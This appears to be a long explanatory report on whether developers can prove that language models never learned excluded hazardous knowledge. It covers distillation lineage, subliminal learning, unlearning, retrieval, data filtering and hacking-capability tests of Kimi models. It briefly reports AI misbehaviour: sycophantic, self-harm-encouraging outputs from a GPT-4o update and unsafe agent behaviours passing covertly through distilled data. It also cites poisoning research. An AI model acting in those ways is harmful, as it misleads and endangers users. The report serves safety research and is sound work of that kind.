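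Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment with invented events effectively tested this case, because a language model wrote the articles from fact sheets. For the models that learned the events from these articles, a developer could have proved that the training data contained none of the fact sheets.

How much of a model's knowledge ends up in its synthetic text depends largely on what the developer asks it to write. If a model trained on papers about a virus is asked only for children's stories, the stories will contain little of the papers' content.

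### Training on another model's predictions

The simplest way to distil a model is to train the student on the teacher's answers, which are synthetic text. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token at each position in a text. This gives the student more information than a written answer, which shows only one choice at each position.

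In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used a version of distillation in which the student writes the training text. They gave the student the first 64 tokens of documents from a public corpus and let it continue them. They then updated the student's weights to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of a teacher whose weights stayed fixed.

If a developer committed to the dataset for such a run, the tree would contain only the openings of those documents. An auditor could read every entry and find nothing about Port Ellery, even though the teacher's knowledge of the almanac shaped every update. The teacher is an input to the training program, so the developer has to commit to its weights as well as to the data. Hiding the teacher inside the program would violate Liu and Sharma's requirement that the training procedure be small.

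### Lineage

A model's lineage is all the data and models that contributed to it, including the data behind any model whose outputs it trained on. Ruling out the routes through other models requires exclusion to hold recursively. A model is clean of an excluded set only if:

- its own training data contain none of the excluded documents;
- nobody put an excluded document into the prompt of a model that wrote part of those data;
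- every model that supplied its starting weights, its synthetic text or its teacher's probabilities is itself clean.

The recursion ends at models that started from random numbers and trained only on text written by people.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtering classifier on examples of the documents they wanted to remove, so under a strict reading, using it would make the corpus unclean. But the classifier only decides whether to keep each document, which passes on at most one bit per decision. It seems reasonable to exempt models that only select text, as long as the verifier can inspect how they select it.

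Suppose the excluded set is 200 papers on a hazardous technique, each 10,000 tokens long. The developer commits to a corpus of 500 million documents that average 1,000 tokens and include none of the papers. A teacher model trained on all 200 papers wrote 15 million of the documents, or 3 percent of the corpus.

The developer can prove the absence of each paper with two paths through the tree, which take 58 hashes, and all 200 proofs are valid. But if one in a thousand of the teacher's documents discusses the technique, the corpus contains 15,000 documents about it. At 15 million tokens, they are seven and a half times as long as the papers. To rule this out, a verifier would need several further proofs:

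1. *Which model wrote each synthetic document.* The developer labels these documents and commits to the teacher's weights, prompts and random seeds, so that the verifier can regenerate a sample. This confirms the labels on the synthetic documents, but it doesn't show that people wrote the unlabelled ones.
2. *What the prompts contained.* The developer proves that none of the papers is in them.
3. *What the teacher trained on.* The developer provides the same exclusion proofs for the teacher's dataset, with a training record that ties that dataset to the teacher's weights.
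4. *What lies further back.* The developer does the same for the teacher's starting weights and for any model that wrote part of the teacher's data.

In this example, the developer can't prove that the teacher's dataset excludes the papers, because it contains them. The developer could remove the 15 million documents and retrain, or have a clean teacher write replacements. It could also keep the documents and run a classifier to show that none discusses the technique, but then the claim depends on what the classifier counts as discussing it.

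The other 97 percent may be harder to clear. If it comes from the recent web, chatbots wrote some of it, usually with no record of which model wrote a page or what that model trained on. A developer could avoid this problem by using only text from before chatbots, or only documents whose authors it knows, but that text could still include a person's summary of the papers.

### Traits that pass through numbers

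Checking the content of the teacher's documents may not be enough either. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from text unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love cats, or some other animal. This model is the teacher.
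2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's preferred animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent. Filtering out mentions of animals could not have prevented this, because the data contained none. But the student acquired a preference for wolves and learned no new facts about them.

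Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's preference when both started from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Their mathematical explanation is that when the two start from the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's had moved.

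Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it disappear when they adjusted all the weights instead of training a small add-on. It also mostly disappeared when they removed the standard opening instruction at test time, which cut the wolf answers to 12.9 percent. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after adjusting all the weights of a much smaller model.

They also found this transfer between different base models, though it was far weaker. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 percent of the small students came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast after training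 on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a skill can transfer in the same way. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that no corpus could have covered. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed every digit and word connected with the task. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text accounted for 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a linear formula fitted to the real data. A student trained only on the teacher's words learned the format of the answers but nothing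 about the network.

The same team did transfer a skill through text alone when the student already had some of it. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent. A student with a different base model did not improve.

The random network is as arbitrary as a door code, yet the student learned part of its behaviour from text in which no reader would have noticed it. A verifier therefore has a reason to ask about the teacher's training even when a classifier has approved all of the teacher's text. But the student learned much less than the teacher knew, shared the teacher's base model, and needed the teacher's probabilities. None of these experiments transferred a set of facts, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure.

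The effect may matter more for behaviour than for knowledge. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour spread to student models through filtered data, with its rate rising by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. It recommends considering the origin of distilled data when assessing the safety of any AI agent.

### Teachers that withhold what they know

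A teacher can also have knowledge that its student barely acquires. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean. They then suppressed its Korean by unlearning, which here means further training that makes a model perform badly on chosen material. A little fine-tuning on Korean text restored its Korean, so the knowledge was still in the weights.

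Lee and colleagues next trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's probabilities on both English and Korean documents. The new model retained the English ability. When they fine-tuned it to restore Korean, it learned much more slowly than the suppressed model had, and in some cases about as slowly as a model whose training data had never contained Korean. Little of the Korean ability had therefore passed to the new model, even though it learned from the suppressed model's probabilities. They got similar results when they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction, except where the unlearning had gone less well.

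Knowledge in the starting weights can survive distillation. Lee and colleagues also trained the original model, which knew Korean, to imitate one that had never seen any. The two then behaved almost identically, but the original model still relearned Korean quickly. Testing only its answers would have suggested that it had no knowledge of the language.

A verifier who applied the recursive rule would reject the student that started from random weights, because Korean text appears throughout its lineage, including in its own distillation data. Yet that student had little advantage in learning Korean over some models that would pass. The rule is therefore stricter than necessary for a student like this one. It is hard to know when to relax the rule, because these models were tiny and a language is a much broader target than a hazardous technique.

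### The case of Kimi K3

If student models learn little of what their teachers' outputs leave out, a model distilled from chatbots that refuse to help with hacking might be poor at hacking. One news site has suggested that this happened to Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 is strong in general, finishing just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

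Kimi K3's hacking ability is well below that level. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying, so refusals probably don't explain the gap.

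The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. But the gap between K3 and the frontier US models could have arisen without any distillation. K3 beat the best earlier open-weight model on both tests, and open-weight models usually trail the leading closed ones by some months.

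Whether Moonshot distilled Claude is disputed. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that by the accusers' logic the company had researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). His objection concerns Fable and doesn't rule out the use of earlier Claude models. Months before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

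Even if the conjecture is right, the teacher's refusals did not keep K3 from learning to hack, since it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. A record of K3's lineage could settle where its training data came from, but publishing a model's weights doesn't provide one. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that an open-weight release can leave a model's data and development history opaque.

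## Knowledge supplied when the model is used

Premise 4 is that nothing about the subject reaches the model while it is being used. This is false if a user gives the Port Ellery model a scan of the almanac. Even if the developer has traced the model's whole lineage and not found the almanac in it, the model can read the figure of 84,000 from the scan.

A model draws its answer *y* from a probability distribution p(*y* | θ, *c*), where θ is its weights and *c* is its prompt, meaning all the text the model has as input when it generates the answer. An exclusion proof restricts the data that produced θ. Someone else chooses *c*, usually long after training, so no commitment to the training data can cover it.

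Models can do new tasks from a description or a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. It leaves the weights unchanged, so software that logs training has nothing to record. Text can enter the prompt by several routes:

| Route | What enters the prompt | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Pasted text and uploaded files, up to the length of a book | The user |
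| Retrieval | Passages that search software picks out of a document collection | Whoever assembled the collection |
| Search tools | Web pages that the model looks up while it works | The model, from whatever is online that day |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations | The model or the service that runs it |

In the harbour example, deleting all four documents left the corpus with 0 bits about the ferry's berth. A user who pastes in the timetable gives the model all 3 bits.

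A prompt can let a model work out a fact that the prompt doesn't state. Suppose the developer of the Port Ellery model deletes the almanac and the table of household sizes but keeps the table that lists 21,000 households. A user mentions that the average household had four people, and the model recalls the number of households and multiplies to get the population. Neither the corpus nor the prompt states the population, so a filter that searched both for that figure would find nothing.

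In the tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues, the user likewise supplies the definition that the developer removed. They count the prompt and anything the model can retrieve as part of its knowledge, along with what the weights hold. On this view, a model with a search tool knows whatever the tool can find.

### Learning a language from one book

Translating Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, is a harmless test of how much a model can learn from a prompt. The language has almost no written texts, but a linguist has described it in a thorough reference grammar. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) gives a model that grammar, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of matching sentences, then tests it on translating new sentences between Kalamang and English. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free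 Grammar Transduction* (2026) credits Tanzer and colleagues with the first attempt at this kind of translation.

*Cartridges* (2025) notes that Kalamang is almost absent from the web. A developer who proved that a corpus contained no Kalamang would therefore come close to proving information exclusion, which is very rare. GPT-2 could learn French from 10 megabytes of stray text, but a model has almost nowhere to learn Kalamang except the prompt. With a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt, models can translate the language, though with many mistakes.

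A later paper, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), compares the whole book with its example sentences alone and with everything except those sentences, to find which parts help. The translated examples generally helped more than the grammatical explanations. One test sentence mentions a father's family and a hundred coconut leaves. With only the example sentences, the model got the coconut leaves mostly right but missed the family and the number. With only the rest of the book, it got the number right but failed on another word. It did worst on this sentence with the whole book.

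*Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a further finding that models have trouble picking out the grammar rule they need and handling complex rules. The results are also hard to judge. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) extends the method to Kanuri so that native speakers could rate the translations, but the speakers sometimes disagreed about which was most natural.

How much a model learns from a prompt therefore depends on the form of the material, and worked examples apparently teach more than rules. It also depends on how well the model uses that material, which developers can improve. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training a model to make better use of the mixed language material in its prompt. A developer could presumably train the same skill for other subjects without using any document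 about the subject a user later brings.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues ran the equivalent test for hazardous biology on the models they had trained on filtered data. The test had three steps:

1. They took 1,000 abstracts from the collection of papers that had supplied the filter's key terms.
2. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question with four options from each abstract. Each question needed a single correct answer that experts would know without the paper. It had to be hard for non-experts, but trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.
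3. They tested the models closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt as well.

In the closed-book test, the filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. In the open-book test they scored much higher, close to the unfiltered model. The paper gives the scores in a bar chart without exact figures. The team suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the text with knowledge in its weights.

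O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. So a developer can build some protection against supplied text into the weights, but people who have the weights can change them. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, all the defences failed. They concluded that filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, and that developers need several layers of defence.

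O'Brien and colleagues compare the test to a search that always finds the right page and never returns anything misleading, so it was easier for the models than real searching would be. It is less clear how much understanding the questions required. The researchers describe them as trivial for anyone with the abstract, but they instructed Claude to write a PhD-level exam whose questions would require deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the paper to hand. If Claude followed those instructions, the filtered models did more than match a sentence to an option, but if the questions were trivial, the test mostly measured reading comprehension. Either way, a single multiple-choice answer is weak evidence about whether a model could help with a project that takes months.

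### What the model adds to the text

O'Brien and colleagues played down the danger in a footnote. They argued that an attacker who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably offers little uplift, meaning ability the person would not have without it. Their own test fits this argument, because they wanted questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, and a person who has the abstract gains almost nothing from the model on such questions.

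In late 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, wrote that he had misjudged this. He had been thinking of the chatbots of mid-2025, which answered questions, but models now work as agents that carry out long tasks. He knows how to program and still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. Someone who already has all the relevant text could likewise gain a lot from a model that does the work the text describes.

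O'Brien's correction seems right for tasks that an agent can do entirely on a computer, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It applies less well to laboratory work, which also requires equipment and practical skill. The footnote's argument still holds when one page contains the whole answer, but it weakens the more work it takes to get from the text to the result. Anyone can buy a grammar of Kalamang, but most people would need a long time to translate with it, while a model can start after reading it once.

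A model that has to find the text for itself may still be slowed by not knowing the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts find answers in their own field on the web more effectively than non-experts do, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test on large models. Such a test would give the same search tools and the same complex task to a model trained on filtered data and a model trained on everything. If the filtered model did clearly worse, excluding the documents would have some value even with the web available. Much of that value would disappear if the user already knew which papers to ask for, which is another reason not to publish the titles in the excluded set.

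To measure uplift, researchers would also have to compare people who have only the text with people who have the text and a model. The Kalamang research is a partial precedent, because in 2024 researchers compared leading models with a person who did not speak the language but had the same materials.

### Hosted services and released weights

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can control much of what its model retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the company could leave hazardous biology out of the training data, keep it in a separate database, and let the model search that database only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

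The company can't choose what users paste in, so it would also have to filter prompts. Shumailov and colleagues expect such filters to be imperfect, because whether a text is harmful depends on its context and because users can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Refusals can also reveal information, since a user who sees the model refuse one chemical recipe and explain another learns which is worth pursuing.

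Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses even this control. Anyone can connect the model to any search tool or document collection, and Casper and colleagues call it trivial for users to switch off filters that run outside the model. The developer can't see how people use the model and can't recall it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose published weights people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

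Filtering is nevertheless unusually valuable for such models because it still works after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, regard it as one of the most durable defences, since users can't reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They still advise developers not to rely on it alone, because it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats online retrieval as a limit on what training-time measures can guarantee. A developer that publishes its weights can offer evidence for the first three premises, but it can't guarantee premise 4, which now depends on what users do.

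### What an exclusion proof needs beside it

For a hosted model, the developer can support premise 4 with further evidence:

- *Closed collections.* The service lists every document collection that the model can search and publishes a fingerprint of each. It can then prove that the excluded documents are absent from these collections with the same sorted trees that it used for the training data, and it has to repeat the proofs whenever a collection changes. A paraphrase in the collection would still pass.
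- *The open web.* Nobody can commit to the whole web. The service can turn off web search for the target subject or limit it to approved sites, and keep signed records of which tools each session used so that an auditor can check that the limits were in force.
- *Text from users.* Filters have to screen pasted text, uploaded files and stored memory. Their error rates will be matters of measurement, unlike the absence of a document from a tree. If the company later trains a model on its users' conversations, the text in them also becomes part of that model's lineage.
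- *Open-book tests.* These measure what the model can do with the subject when the other limits fail. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any significant change to the training data, the model's tools and agent abilities, or the way they release it.

An auditor who had only the exclusion proof would have no reason to recheck the model when it gained web access.

Developers that plan to publish a model's weights can limit its tools and sources only until they release them. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 was first tested by vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered through a hosted service, and released as weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping some layers of a model on the developer's servers, so that nobody can run the whole model independently. Limits on tools and sources can last as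 long as those layers are withheld, but withholding them slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct them.

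## What models trained on filtered data still know

Even if nobody supplies the missing text while the model is in use, a model trained on filtered data may still know something about the target subject, because the filter missed some documents or because the documents it kept teach part of the subject. This is called residual knowledge. Researchers measure it by training two models in the same way, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and giving both the same tests. This is expensive because each filter requires training a new model from scratch. The computing contract for the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000, and its models are small by current standards. Most of the controlled evidence therefore comes from small models.

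### Scoring well without the question

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, so the models trained on the smaller, filtered corpora saw a little of their text twice. The researchers then tested all the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology bordering on biological weapons. The questions cover harmless facts that usually accompany dangerous knowledge, as a proxy for that knowledge. A low score suggests that a model lacks these facts, but it doesn't directly show what the model could help someone do.

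WMDP-Bio has a serious flaw, which is that many of its questions can be answered from the options alone. Always picking the longest option gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models only the four options, without the question, and the models still chose correctly between 50 and 55 percent of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. On those 405, the unfiltered model scored 73 percent, and the strictly filtered model, which had never trained on the flagged documents, still scored 49 percent.

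The researchers dropped the 405 questions and used the other 868 as a harder multiple-choice test. They also ran a cloze test, which doesn't show the model the options. For each question, the software measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for answer length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Because the model can't compare the options, most test-taking tricks don't work. Some questions make no sense without their options (one answer is "Both A and C"), so the cloze test used only 1,076 of the full 1,273.

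| Test | Unfiltered | Stricter filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 868 questions (guessing: 25%) | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Cloze, 1,076 questions (guessing: 25%) | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, the stricter filter removed only about two-fifths of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The remaining ten points could come from knowledge the filter missed or from test-taking tricks that still work on the 868 questions.

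One of the team's failed experiments supports the second explanation. They had Claude rewrite the excluded papers with false biology and mixed the results into the annealing data, hoping to make the filtered models more ignorant. Further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents shouldn't teach a model true facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models became familiar with the vocabulary, which let them exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a score somewhat above chance on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a model knows anything about the subject.

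A filter could also make a model seem to know less than it does by removing quizzes that would have taught it how to take multiple-choice tests. To check this, the team trained an unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Models trained with the two filters score within one or two points of each other on both knowledge tests, and each filter comes out ahead on one test. With about a thousand questions, chance alone can produce a gap that size. The experiment is good evidence that filtering worked, but it can't show which of the two excluded sets was better to remove.

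The filter may also have had little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent on the full question set, which is barely better than always picking the longest answer. On the cloze test it scored 11 points above guessing, so any filter could lower its score by at most that much. A much larger model would have learned far more biology from the same corpus, and the team left to future work the question of whether the same filter would have kept all of that out.

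The filtered models lost almost nothing on the general tests, which is surprising given how crude the filter was. Its list of 6,178 key terms included "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". On a sample that mixed scientific papers with ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The general tests cover common sense, reading comprehension and school subjects, so they could easily miss lost knowledge in a narrower field. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests don't measure.

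### How long the ignorance lasts

If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train it further, so it matters whether the model would quickly relearn the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still resisted relearning the subject. According to the paper, safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

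The contrast was clearer when the team instead trained the models further on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working on the model that had it. Unlike the filtered models, that model had already learned the subject, so further training of any kind could bring the knowledge back.

The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of each model's original training data. Rosati and colleagues dispute how durable the removal is. They report that in their tests of the same models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse.

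### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it concerns the target subject. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering single tokens does better. They chose medicine as the target subject and biology as the neighbouring subject that the models should keep, because models as small as theirs have no dangerous abilities to measure. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and trained on educational web pages. The procedure went as follows:

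1. They labelled the tokens in a sample of 128,000 documents as medical or not. To do this they used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into thousands of separate features. They found 600 features that concern medicine, and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens needed only a weak response to one, so that the label covered a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.
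2. They trained a small classifier to imitate these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.
3. They ran the classifier over the whole training corpus.
4. During training, the software ignored the medical tokens when it calculated how to adjust the weights. In one version, called masking, the model still saw these tokens as context for the words that followed. In the other, called removal, a blank placeholder took their place.

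For comparison, they trained other models on a corpus from which a similar classifier had removed whole documents.

Rathi and Radford measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to predict it equally well. They call the ratio of the filtered model's training computation to this estimate the slowdown. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered out documents and more than 7,000 when they removed tokens.

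These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. In this series of models, the amount of training data grew along with the number of weights, so computation grew roughly with the square of the size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with some 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an ordinary model with about 21 million weights. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure presumably depends on extending a trend line and is best read as "very large".

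The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common, open-ended health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

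The effects of the better filters also lasted longer under further training. Rathi and Radford compared the filters with a standard unlearning method applied to a model that had already learned medicine. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text as the unlearned model to catch up with the ordinary model. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much.

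Removing medical tokens from the training data made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, that model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused other questions no more than before. The model trained on filtered documents refused almost all kinds of questions at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. It can't do much more than that, since their filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A tester therefore can't conclude from a model's refusal that it knows the answer.

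Masked medical sentences stay in the corpus and pass through the model, but the training program does not update the model on its predictions of them. The finished model would know little about the masked subject, yet the developer could not give an exclusion proof, because the documents are still in the corpus. Useful evidence would be a proof that the training program had applied the mask.

A 2025 filtering study by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic also used classifiers to pick out whole documents to remove. Rathi and Radford cite it and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that careful document filtering suppresses knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

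### Documents that the filter misses

Every classifier makes mistakes, and experiments show that the documents it misses matter. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random, and even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it removed far more text, partly made up for this. This works because a large model with enough training can still learn other subjects from the remaining text, which contains almost nothing on the target subject. The researchers tried thresholds that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens, and the most aggressive ones made the models worse at everything.

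In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a filter misses documents, using texts whose correct labels they knew. They had a language model translate a collection of short English children's stories into Spanish, then trained models with 64 million weights on both languages, with Spanish as the subject to be filtered out. With a perfect filter, the model learned no Spanish, but its Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through.

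Another approach trains the model on all the data but reserves a small part of the network for the target subject, in this case Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish adjusts only that part. Text labelled as English trains the rest while the reserved part is switched off, and unlabelled text can adjust the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero. Unlabelled Spanish stories also affect mostly the reserved part, because the model already handles Spanish there. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

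The team repeated the comparison on English Wikipedia with a model of 254 million weights, using biology as the target subject. Wikipedia's own automatic topic classifier labeled whole articles. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. A strict filter also removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model knew less biology after strict filtering, so removing only the biology articles had left some biology information in those other categories.

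Shilov and colleagues also counted how much further training each model needed before it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved part set to zero | 92 million tokens |

Both filters lasted far longer than unlearning did. But the strict filter, which also removed three other subject areas, lasted only about 8 percent longer than the weak one. The model with the reserved part did as well as the strict filter, even though its training data included every biology article, and it kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It learned everything else slightly less efficiently, as if it had been trained with about 5 percent less computation.

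No exclusion proof is possible for that model. Excluding certain documents from the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is ignorant, as the strict and weak filters show, and a model can be ignorant even if they were included.

### Whether filters work better or worse on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filter they tried. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters. They base this on data poisoning research, which found that the number of malicious documents an attacker must plant in a corpus stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow.

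If the number of documents needed to teach a model a subject stays constant as the corpus grows, a filter that works on a small corpus can fail on a larger one without becoming less accurate. Suppose that 500 relevant documents are enough and that the filter misses one in a hundred. In a corpus with 10,000 relevant documents, it would let 100 through, which is too few. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 relevant documents, it would let 1,000 through, and the model would learn the subject.

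The two findings can be reconciled because a slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The gap between them can widen with scale even as the filtered model learns more about the subject. A regulator cares about the absolute level of knowledge. With enough extra computation, a model trained on filtered documents could know more about the subject than the smaller unfiltered model that originally worried the regulator.

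Neither side has tested the largest models, which matter most. The evidence from poisoning is indirect, since planting a particular behaviour in a model differs from teaching it a field of knowledge. Rathi and Radford's trend is direct evidence, but it stops at 1.8 billion weights, and they warn that it might reverse if a model is capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter. They want experiments beyond 7 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

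### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided some evidence at that size in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report, the company removed data related to hacking from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning exercises, and kept general coding skills. It planned to publish the weights by November 4 and did not want them to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

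Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The filtered model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version from before the removal and 33.3 percent for K3, the predecessor. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, also gives the 90.5 percent figure.

Without the filter, K3.1 Pro would have scored 57.2 points higher than K3. The filter cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, to 47.7. The filtered model still succeeds more than twice as often as K3 on this test.

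The filter looks somewhat more effective when the same results are counted as failures. The unfiltered version failed 9.5 percent of the time and the filtered one 19 percent, twice as often. The unfiltered version was already close to the maximum score, where a test can't register much difference between strong models. A harder set of exploits might or might not have separated the two versions more clearly. Moonshot has not published the test, so nobody outside the company can examine the tasks or see which ones only the filtered version failed. Maier (2026) also cautions in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

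Moonshot did no new pretraining for K3.1 Pro. It started from the same base model as K3 and added much more reinforcement learning. According to the forum summary, Moonshot removed the hacking data from mid-training, which O'Brien and colleagues call annealing, and from the reinforcement learning. The news report's phrase "training corpus" therefore suggests broader filtering than Moonshot did. K3.1 Pro was still built on whatever K3's base model learned about hacking from the web during pretraining.

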